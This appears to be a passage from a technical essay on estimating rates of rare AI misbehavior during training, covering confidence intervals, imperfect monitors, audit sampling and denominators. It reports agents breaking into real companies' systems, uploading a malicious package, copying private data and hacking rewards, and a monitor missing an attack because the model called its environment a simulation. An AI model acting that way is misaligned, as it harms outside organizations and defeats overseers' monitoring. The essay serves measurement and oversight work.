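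These incidents are weaker evidence that the harm will be irreversible. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the Hugging Face breach had limited immediate consequences, although similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. In the breach, agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, which was hard to undo. The argument does not apply when a laboratory can fully repair the damage. In those cases, it makes more sense to allow for the expected damage than to insist on zero events.

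**Size.** Many episodes in a run may give the agent no route to a production system, so the total number of rollouts can exaggerate the exposure. The rate among the remaining episodes is then correspondingly higher, so the expected count is the same. The argument would fail if the rate fell fast enough during the run. For example, if the rate starts at one in a million and halves after every million rollouts, the expected count is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2 however long the run lasts.

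The available evidence gives little reason to count on an agent behaving this way, though one that learned from its mistakes might. The penalized Atari agents never stopped causing catastrophes. The small language model that Zhang and colleagues rewarded for correct code settled at a harm rate above zero. In the run that OpenAI examined after its incident, unauthorized communication became more frequent as training went on.

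**Saturation.** Another complaint is that in a large enough run, the probability of at least one event is close to 1 for every model. Over a billion rollouts, a model that misbehaves once in 10 million rollouts and one that misbehaves once in 100,000 both have a probability of practically 100%, though the first is expected to produce 100 events and the second 10,000. Rate or expected count is therefore better for comparing models, but the probability still matters when deciding whether to start the run, because the laboratory needs to know if a severe event is nearly certain. The probability also becomes useful for comparing models again if the laboratory counts only the most serious acts, which are rarer.

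**Variation between runs.** A harder objection is that a laboratory carries out each frontier run only once, so it cannot observe how often runs of that design end badly. The rate of misbehavior across the run's millions of rollouts is enough to estimate this probability if every run of the same design would have the same rate. But suppose that the model develops a bad habit in half of such runs, which produce ten events on average, while the other half produce none. The average is then five events per run, which would imply a 99.3% probability of at least one event if all runs had the same rate. The true probability is about 50%, and no amount of data from a single run would show that the rate varies between runs.

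**Unequal runs.** The measure gives a larger run a worse score even when the model is the same, because the larger run is more dangerous to carry out. Someone choosing between models should therefore compare rates, while someone deciding whether to go ahead with a run needs the total. For the second decision, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

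### From counting catastrophes to cost rates and worst runs

The problem of unequal runs came up early in research on *safe exploration*, which studies how an agent can learn by trial and error without doing harm on the way. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. A step cost 1 if the robot did something unsafe and 0 otherwise. Instead of reporting the total, they divided it by the length of the run:

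cost rate = sum of all costs during training / total number of steps.

They argued that a rate is more intuitive than a total and allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. A rate is also easy to convert into an average per episode. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost rate is 0.02 per step, the average training episode has a cost of 20, which is within a limit of 25.

Ray and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses of the cost rate. First, a long run can "average away" harm done early in training. For example, a run with 1,000 unsafe steps in its first million has a cost rate of 0.1%. After nine million more steps, all of them safe, the rate falls to 0.01%, although the harm is the same. Second, a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

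Their results show how much safer a finished model can look than the run that produced it. One algorithm adjusted its penalty for unsafe steps during training. By the end, the amount by which its costs exceeded the permitted limit was only 2.6% of the ordinary algorithm's, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of the ordinary algorithm's. The gap is partly because the first figure counts only costs above the limit, while the second counts all of them. The safer algorithm also earned only 24% of the ordinary algorithm's reward.

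Neither a total nor a cost rate deals with differences between runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how much performance varies over time within a run, between runs of the same algorithm, and between rollouts of a finished model. For the bad end of each distribution they used *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. For a performance score X,

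CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α, the value at risk, is the score that marks off the worst share α of outcomes. CVaR is therefore the average of the outcomes in that worst share. For a quantity such as the number of severe events, where high values are bad, the average is over the highest values instead.

In a hypothetical set of 20 training runs with the same recipe, 18 have 2 severe events each, one has 40 and one has 200. The median is 2 and the mean is 13.8. The CVaR for the worst 10% is the average of the worst two runs, or 120, which shows much better what an unlucky laboratory would face. Chan and colleagues found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

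They also measured how far a run's performance drops below its earlier peak. The equivalent for misbehavior would be how far the rate has risen above its earlier low. This would have shown the late jump in Road Runner deaths, which an average over the whole run partly hides.

CVaR is less helpful for very rare acts within a run. Suppose one rollout in a million has a severity of 10 and the rest have zero. The worst 1% of a million rollouts contains 10,000 rollouts with an average severity of only 0.001, so the rare event again barely affects the average. To avoid this, α has to be about as small as the event's rate, and estimating the average then requires enough rollouts to observe the event several times.

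Later work in safe exploration has focused on limiting costs during learning. *DOPE* (2021) requires every policy the agent uses while learning to be safe. Since the agent does not know in advance which policies are safe, the method assumes that its designers can supply one to start from. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) returns control to a safe policy like this when necessary, and proves that the expected cost of a trajectory stays below a limit *d* with probability 1 − δ, where δ is a small chance that the method's model of the environment is wrong. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) instead adjusts how cautiously the agent explores to keep the average cost within a limit. It controls costs poorly early in training, when the agent has too little data to estimate them.

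Limiting each trajectory's expected cost to *d* still lets the total grow with the length of the run. A million trajectories with an expected cost just under 0.001 each could add up to nearly 1,000, so a designer who wants to limit the total has to make *d* smaller as the run gets longer.

### Evaluating the process over many runs

Chan and colleagues could repeat their runs because the tasks were small video games and simulated robots. Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes something similar for advanced AI. *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* suggests testing the code that trains and aligns a model instead of the one model it produces.

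The training code would run from the beginning in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors. For each environment, researchers would write a program that checks whether the resulting model had failed, for example by taking control from the people in the simulation. They could let the simulated events play out to the end, which would be too dangerous in the real world.

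The guarantee is statistical. If the process fails in a share ε of environments, the chance that it passes *n* independently drawn environments is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5% and n = 60, the chance is 4.6%, so passing all 60 would be strong evidence that the process fails in fewer than 5% of such environments.

Sixty results require sixty complete training runs. Kalai acknowledges that this is expensive and says that researchers would have to make the method much more efficient. The guarantee also covers only environments drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, so it applies to the real world only if the real world is a plausible draw from that distribution. Kalai responds that a broad range of simulations is more likely to expose a problem than a single attempt to imitate reality, just as a drug trial on many people is informative about someone who was not in it. There was no paper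 on the idea when Kalai presented it, although it drew loosely on one from 2021.

Shorter runs cost less, but they are a weaker test for rare acts. Suppose a full-size run has a 50% chance of at least one severe event, or an expected count of 0.69. A run with a thousandth as many rollouts, at the same rate, has an expected count of 0.00069 and a 0.07% chance of an event. Sixty such runs would have about a 96% chance of producing no severe events at all, even though half of full-size runs would have at least one.

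## What a handful of events, or none, can show

A laboratory can only estimate the misbehavior rate *p* by counting events in a sample of rollouts. When misbehavior is rare, that count depends heavily on chance, so two careful tests of the same model could easily give different estimates.

The figures below apply when reviewers recognize every event, events are independent, and the laboratory chose the number of rollouts in advance. Faulty monitors, clustered events and repeated checks of the data as it accumulates all make the uncertainty larger than these figures indicate.

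### How precision depends on the count

A single rollout contributes 1 to the count with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The estimated rate from *n* rollouts therefore has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, a review of methods from engineering, divide the standard deviation by *p* to get the relative error:

δ = √((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np).

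Precision depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of events in the sample. The relative error is 50% when np is 4 and 10% when np is 100. A relative error of δ requires n ≈ 1/(pδ²) rollouts, so an error of 10% takes about 100/p. For a one-in-a-million act, that is 100 million rollouts, or nearly 20 times the 5.3 million outputs in the training of R1-Zero. A relative error of 1% would take 10 billion.

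The error has to be measured relative to the true rate because the absolute error is always tiny. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.0001 percentage points, but a billion rollouts would produce about a thousand events instead of none.

In practice, people replace the unknown *np* with the observed count *k* and report a relative error of 1/√k. This works well for 100 events but is meaningless for zero.

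### When nothing happens

If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand made popular in a 1983 medical article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. By this rule, a thousand clean rollouts are compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 330, and 5.3 million with any rate up to about 1 in 1.8 million.

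Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 article. A contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. Zero reactions in 167 patients is weak evidence of an improvement, because the old agent would have a 78% chance of the same result.

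The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for a safety test with 520 prompts. A clean result is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the same test barely distinguishes the models. At these lower rates, exactly one harmful answer would be slightly stronger evidence, because it is 1.5 times as likely from the worse model.

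People also misuse the rule of three by treating the bound as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug regulation, where official guidance tells companies to apply the rule to side effects found after approval but not seen in the trials. This can make those side effects look more common than they are.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding bounds together makes the exaggeration worse. Suppose a run contains ten types of task in equal numbers, and a laboratory tests 1,000 rollouts of each type and sees no misbehavior. The bound for each type is 0.3%, and averaging the ten bounds gives 0.3% for the run. But all 10,000 rollouts were clean, so the correct bound for the run's average rate is 0.03%. The bound for any one type is still 0.3%.

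Finally, *n* should include only rollouts in which the act could have happened and someone would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who read that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested a method for preventing reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Some of its agents never hacked, but they had trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that has not learned to do anything well has no opportunity to hack, so those runs put no useful bound on how often a fully trained agent would hack.

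### Intervals for one event, four events and thirty

The same reasoning works when there are some events. For an observed count *k*, the upper end U of an exact 95% interval is the expected count that would make *k* or fewer events only 2.5% likely. The lower end L is the expected count that would make *k* or more events only 2.5% likely. With the Poisson distribution, the two conditions are

P(K ≤ k | U) = 0.025 and P(K ≥ k | L) = 0.025.

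The Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934, applies the same conditions to the binomial distribution and gives limits for the rate directly. The table compares both with the normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ = k/n is the observed rate.

| Events in 1,000 rollouts | Expected count (exact Poisson) | Rate (Clopper–Pearson) | Rate (normal approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
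| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 0.37% | 0 to 0 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.0025% to 0.56% | −0.10% to 0.30% |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 0.11% to 1.02% | 0.01% to 0.79% |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.03% to 4.26% | 1.94% to 4.06% |

The top row has 3.7 instead of the 3 in the rule of three because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a paper on comparing language models, gives the exact upper bound as 1 − 0.025^(1/n). Published bounds for zero events can differ by almost a quarter for this reason alone.

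For larger samples, dividing the Poisson limits by the number of rollouts gives the interval for the rate. One event in a million rollouts is compatible with any rate from 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000, so the upper limit is 220 times the lower. With four events the upper limit is about 9 times the lower, and with thirty it is about twice the lower. A second or third event therefore improves the estimate far more than a hundredth does.

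### Why the normal approximation fails

The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations come to follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show what goes wrong when the test is small. If every result is the same, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as though the rate were certain. The interval also extends below zero whenever

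p̂ < 1 / (1 + n/z²), with z = 1.96.

In a large sample, this happens for any count of three or fewer.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated 80,000 sets of test results from models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They accept that the method works for tests with thousands of examples.

The normal interval is reliable only when the number of events is large, and for rare events even a million rollouts can produce too few. If the true rate is one in a million, the interval from a million rollouts contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such samples have no events at all. The simulations would not have revealed this, since they drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1.

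The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, doesn't help when no events were observed. Every resample will contain no events, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width, as *Scoring What Matters* notes.

Later work agrees on which methods to avoid. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found the normal approximation and the basic bootstrap the least accurate of the methods it tested in simulations, although the lowest rate it simulated was 50%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against the bootstrap for tests with fewer than 100 items. It also criticizes a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, because the method becomes less accurate beyond about 125 questions. That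 criticism doesn't apply to intervals for a single rate.

There is less agreement about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. For very rare events, the extra width is probably worth it. When the expected number of events is just under 0.18, a 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time, because a single event pushes its lower end above the true rate. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

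### How a prior fills the gap

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, a probability distribution representing what the analyst believed about the rate beforehand. The prior for a rate is usually a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) carries about as much information as having already seen *a* events in a + b rollouts. After *k* events in *n* new rollouts, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with a mean of (a + k)/(a + b + n).

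When *k* is large, a small value of *a* hardly matters. When *k* is zero, the posterior mean is proportional to *a*, so it depends directly on a number that did not come from the data. Winkler and colleagues demonstrate this with the 167 patients:

| Prior | Belief before the data | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | Every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible | 0.59% | 1.8% |
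| Beta(0.042, 27.96) | Average risk equals the old agent's 0.15%, and the risk is 95% likely to be under 0.75% | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The upper bounds differ by a factor of 16 and the means by a factor of 27, even though the patients are the same and none had a reaction. Choosing a "neutral" prior does not remove the problem, because statisticians use several. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice, gives an upper bound of about 1.1%, and smaller equal values of *a* and *b* bring the bound closer to zero. Beta(1, 1) is not very neutral, since it gives even odds that more than half of all patients will have a serious reaction.

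Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they already know. For a training run, that could mean a prior based on how often earlier models misbehaved. But a new model may have learned a habit that its predecessors lacked. The prior would then be falsely reassuring, and there would be too little data to correct it. A laboratory that uses such a prior should at least also report the bound without it.

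They also show that treating a cautious upper bound as an estimate can be misleading. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had correctly cleared about 13,000 babies before her. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate puts the chance that she had the disorder below 2%. Using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice instead puts it at about 5%. The bound overstated the false-positive rate, which made the disorder look less likely. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it used an upper bound on its monitor's false-alarm rate to decide whether an alert was real.

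### Comparing two runs

Suppose that run A has 3 events, run B has 9, and both have the same number of rollouts. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*, describe an exact test for this situation, which they apply to machine failures in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The test takes the total of 12 events as given and asks how they would divide between the runs if the rates were equal. Each event would then be as likely to fall in one run as in the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that 9 or more fall in run B is

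(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 7.3%,

where the four numbers are the ways of choosing which 9, 10, 11 or 12 of the events belong to run B. A two-sided test, which also counts splits that favor run B, gives 14.6%. By the usual 5% standard, a threefold difference in counts is therefore compatible with equal rates. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is just as inconclusive, since run B's rate could be anything from a quarter lower than run A's to 17 times higher.

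The test doesn't require the underlying rate, and it is easy to adapt to runs with different numbers of rollouts. If run B had three times as many rollouts and the rates were equal, each event would have a 75% chance of falling in run B, so we would expect 9 of the 12 events there.

Fixing the total makes the test somewhat cautious. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) found that exact tests that leave the total free are better at detecting a real difference between two proportions. But a more sensitive test would probably not settle this case, because even the rough normal approximation gives 8%. More data would help. If both runs were twice as long and had 6 and 18 events, the two-sided result would be 2.3%.

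The same arithmetic applies to fixes. If five events occur before a fix and none after, the two-sided p-value is 6.3%, which just misses the 5% standard even though the fix appears to have eliminated the problem. In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, two attacks succeeded on one model and five on the other, which gives a p-value of 45% even if every attack was independent.

Detecting a more modest improvement takes many more events. If a fix halves the rate and the laboratory tests both versions equally, about two thirds of the events should come from the old version, compared with half if the fix had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the laboratory needs about 75 events, roughly 50 from the old version and 25 from the new one. If the old rate was one in a million, that means about 50 million rollouts of each version.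 With expected counts of 10 and 5, the test would detect the improvement about one time in five, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that the fix had not worked.

### Why a few runs say little about the next one

The exact test compares two particular runs, not the methods that produced them. With 300 events in one run and 900 in the other, the test would clearly show that the rates differed. But two runs of the same method might differ just as much, as in the earlier example of a bad habit that develops in only half of the runs.

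Researchers have studied this problem mostly through scores rather than misbehavior. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that papers typically relied on 3 to 10 runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 Atari games and drew smaller groups of runs from the results. The median scores varied so much between groups that one published ranking may have been reversed. Reliable medians on these games took closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting bootstrap intervals, although even these were too narrow with three runs.

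Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such intervals don't measure how much individual runs differ. An interval around an average shows how well researchers know the average, so it shrinks as they add runs, even if the runs vary as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood ran each of two algorithms 100 times on 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failures. They recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles instead.

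That range is only informative with many runs. A set of five contains no failures 17% of the time if 30% of runs fail, and 77% of the time if 5% fail. Five runs without a failure therefore leave a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, on the share of runs that would fail. The spread is also hard to estimate from five runs. Even when results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the calculated one.

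A run can't always be repeated exactly. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* relied mostly on one run per setting. It fixed the random seeds (the starting numbers for the software's random choices), but notes that results can still vary because the software doesn't fully control every source of randomness.

A laboratory usually has only one run of a frontier model. If 100 million rollouts pass without a severe event, the upper bound on the average rate in that run is 3 in 100 million, but the upper bound on the share of such runs that would contain a severe event is 95%.

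## Counting with monitors that make mistakes

The intervals for small counts assume that someone recognizes every event, but nobody can read millions of transcripts. Laboratories therefore rely on *monitors*, automated or human checks that flag transcripts that may contain misbehavior. Many are AI models with written instructions about what to look for. Every monitor misses some misbehavior and flags some innocent transcripts. When misbehavior is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags by a hundred to one.

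### Why most flags are false

A monitor's *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of misbehaving rollouts that it flags. Its *false-positive rate*, f, is the share of innocent rollouts that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged rollouts that really contain misbehavior:

precision = Se·p / (Se·p + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the true rate *p* is 1 in 100,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. A million rollouts then divide, on average, as follows:

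| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No misbehavior | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

The precision is 9/1,009, or 0.9%, so a reviewer reads about 112 flagged transcripts for each real case. The flag is still informative because it multiplies the odds of misbehavior by Se/f, or 900, but those odds started at only 1 in 100,000.

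Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch one more real case, but the thousand false flags would remain. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about Se·p, or 9 in a million.

The same monitor would have a precision of 90% if misbehavior occurred in 1% of rollouts, so testing a monitor on transcripts full of misbehavior makes it look much more precise than it will be in practice. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If reward hacking were 100 times rarer in the same number of transcripts, the models would make 20 real catches and raise at least 3,000 false alarms, and their precision would fall below 1%.

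Longer episodes are more likely to contain a false alarm. If a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags one innocent action in a thousand, an innocent episode of 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

### Correcting the observed rate

The share of rollouts that a monitor flags, *r*, mixes real cases with false alarms:

r = Se·p + f(1 − p).

Solving for *p* gives

p = (r − f) / (Se − f).

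Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* reviews its use in estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction can matter even for fairly common behavior. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a classifier that looked for mild "biased reasoning" in training, where a model recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and acted against it. The classifier flagged about 2.5% of Mythos 5.1's episodes. If its sensitivity was 90%, the true rate was 2.8% with no false positives, 1.7% with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.6% with a false-positive rate of 2%.

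Changes in the flagged share over time are easier to interpret than its level. For Mythos Preview, the share fell from 4.1% early in training to 2.1% late in training. If the monitor's false-positive rate was constant, it cancels out of the difference, so false alarms alone could not explain the fall. But error rates might not stay constant, because training changes how a model writes the text that the monitor classifies.

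The correction is unreliable for very rare acts. In the example of a million rollouts, the expected 1,009 flags would give the correct rate, 1 in 100,000. But that estimate depends on just nine flags beyond the 1,000 expected false ones, and the number of flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32. The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore 3.5 in 100,000, which is 3.5 times the true rate. Nearly 40% of the time, the monitor raises fewer than 1,000 flags and the estimated rate is negative. Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, but doing so here makes the average estimate about twice the true rate.

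More rollouts would reduce this noise, but it would take about 50 million to get the relative error down to 50%, compared with 400,000 with a perfect monitor.

A small error in the false-positive rate distorts the estimate even more, and collecting more rollouts does not help. If *f* is really 0.11% and the analyst believes it is 0.10%, the monitor raises about 1,109 flags and the formula gives a rate of 12 in 100,000, which is 12 times too high. Measuring *f* precisely enough to keep this error below half the true rate would take about 49 million reliably labeled innocent transcripts. Labeling that many ordinary transcripts would turn up almost 500 real cases, which would make the correction unnecessary.

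### A cheap filter, a careful review and a random audit

The usual solution is to have a cheap monitor filter all the transcripts and a more careful reviewer check the ones it flags, because carefully reviewing every transcript would cost too much. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident. METR used AI to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments for roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript if the fragments cost nothing. At that price, checking the 1,009 flagged rollouts in the example would cost about $300,000, and checking all one million would cost $300 million. Ordinary rollouts would probably cost less to check, since many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

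If the reviewer makes no mistakes, they reject every false flag, and the laboratory counts 9 real cases without needing to know *f*. But a reviewer who recognizes 90% of real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of false flags would report about 18 cases, of which only 8 are real.

Even a perfect reviewer can't find misbehavior that the filter never passed on. To estimate how much the filter missed, the laboratory has to audit a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. If reviewers read a share *b* of the flagged transcripts and find *k* real cases, and read a share *a* of the unflagged ones and find *x* more, the estimated total is

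K̂ = k/b + x/a.

Each case counts for more when reviewers had a smaller chance of finding it. A missed case that turns up in a 1% audit stands for 100. If the flagged transcripts contain F real cases and the unflagged ones contain M, the variance of the estimate is about

F(1 − b)/b + M(1 − a)/a.

When reviewers read every flagged transcript, *b* is 1 and the first term vanishes. In the example, the filter misses one case, so M is 1:

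| Share of unflagged transcripts audited | Transcripts audited | Chance of finding the missed case | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 32 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10% | 3 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 50% | 1 |

With a 1% audit, the estimate is 9 events 99% of the time and 109 events the other 1%. These estimates average 10, the correct count, but no single audit produces an estimate of 10. These standard errors also cover only the uncertainty about what happened in this particular million rollouts. A prediction for the next million has to include chance variation in the number of events as well.

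An audit that finds no missed cases is also weak evidence that the filter catches most of them. By the rule of three, if reviewers find none in 10,000 of the million transcripts, there could still be up to about 300, which would put the filter's sensitivity at only 3%. To be 95% confident that the filter had missed fewer than ten, reviewers would have to check about 26% of the unflagged transcripts and find none.

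Audits are much better at exposing a filter that misses many cases. If the filter had missed 500, a 1% audit would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Laboratories can also audit some transcripts at a higher rate, such as those that scored just below the filter's cutoff. The estimate stays correct on average as long as every unflagged transcript has some chance of selection and reviewers weight each result by the inverse of that chance.

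OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a longer sequence of checks on the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Suppose a hypothetical system has four checks in sequence, and each passes on 90% of the real cases that reach it and 5% of the innocent ones. If their errors are independent, the four together catch 66% of real cases and wrongly flag only about 6 innocent rollouts in a million. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about half of the final flags would be real, but the system would miss about a third of the misbehavior.

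### Where an estimate of sensitivity comes from

OpenAI evaluates its monitoring system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. Recorded and simulated cases can show how well the system detects acts that somebody already knew about or thought to invent. An audit of ordinary traffic can also estimate how often the system misses other acts, if the audit samples transcripts at random with known probabilities and includes some that no layer flagged. This is hard in practice. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real-world traffic.

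Sensitivity can also vary widely between cases. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organizations. The monitor flagged about half of Claude Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's, and Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

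The system would have caught the third incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and described it. With two of three incidents caught, the exact 95% confidence interval for the monitor's sensitivity runs from 9% to 99%. The more serious problem is that a sensitivity estimate from Opus 4.7 would have been badly wrong for Mythos 5.

If a monitor with sensitivity Se flags no events in n rollouts, the rule of three, adjusted for missed events, gives an upper bound on the rate of about 3/(n·Se). For a million rollouts, the bound is 1 in 300,000 at 90% sensitivity and about 1 in 3,300 at 1% sensitivity.

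Walter and Irwig's *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* reviews ways to estimate error rates when no definitive classification exists. A simple related method compares two monitors. Suppose reviewers confirm 12 real cases flagged by monitor A and 10 flagged by monitor B, including 8 flagged by both. Monitor B found 8 of A's 12 cases, which suggests that B's sensitivity is about 67% and that there are about 10/0.67, or 15, cases in total. The monitors found 14 between them, so they probably missed about one. This calculation assumes that the monitors miss cases independently. If both relied on the model's written reasoning, they would tend to miss the same cases, and the estimated total would be too low.

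### Anthropic's scans of its own transcripts

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar events. It reviewed 141,006 runs (single attempts at an evaluation, not whole training processes) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

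In each incident, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to the fictional target's. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In total, the three incidents involved six runs.

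Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant records because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

The July search missed the January incident because the incident's transcript was not among the 141,006 runs searched. Neither a perfect monitor nor a random audit of those runs could have found it.

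Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. In the second stage, Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no other case of similar or worse severity.

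Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check on the scan's sensitivity, but four out of four only shows, with 95% confidence, that the sensitivity is above 47%. Even that bound may be too high, because earlier searches had been able to find these incidents. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, there could still be about 140,000 missed cases. A laboratory also can't count on victims to report what its monitors miss. By the time of the July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the activity.

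The result also covers only a particular kind of misbehavior. The first stage could easily have missed a model that deleted a user's files without accessing the internet.

### Choosing the denominator

The scans allow several calculations, with very different results:

| Count | Divided by | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 evaluation runs | 1 in 47,000 | Separate incidents per cybersecurity run with possible internet access |
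| 6 runs | 141,006 evaluation runs | 1 in 23,500 | Share of those runs that broke into a real system |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million | Known incidents per transcript in a very broad collection |
| 4 incidents | 9.2 million flagged transcripts | 1 in 2.3 million | How rarely the first filter's flags led to an incident |

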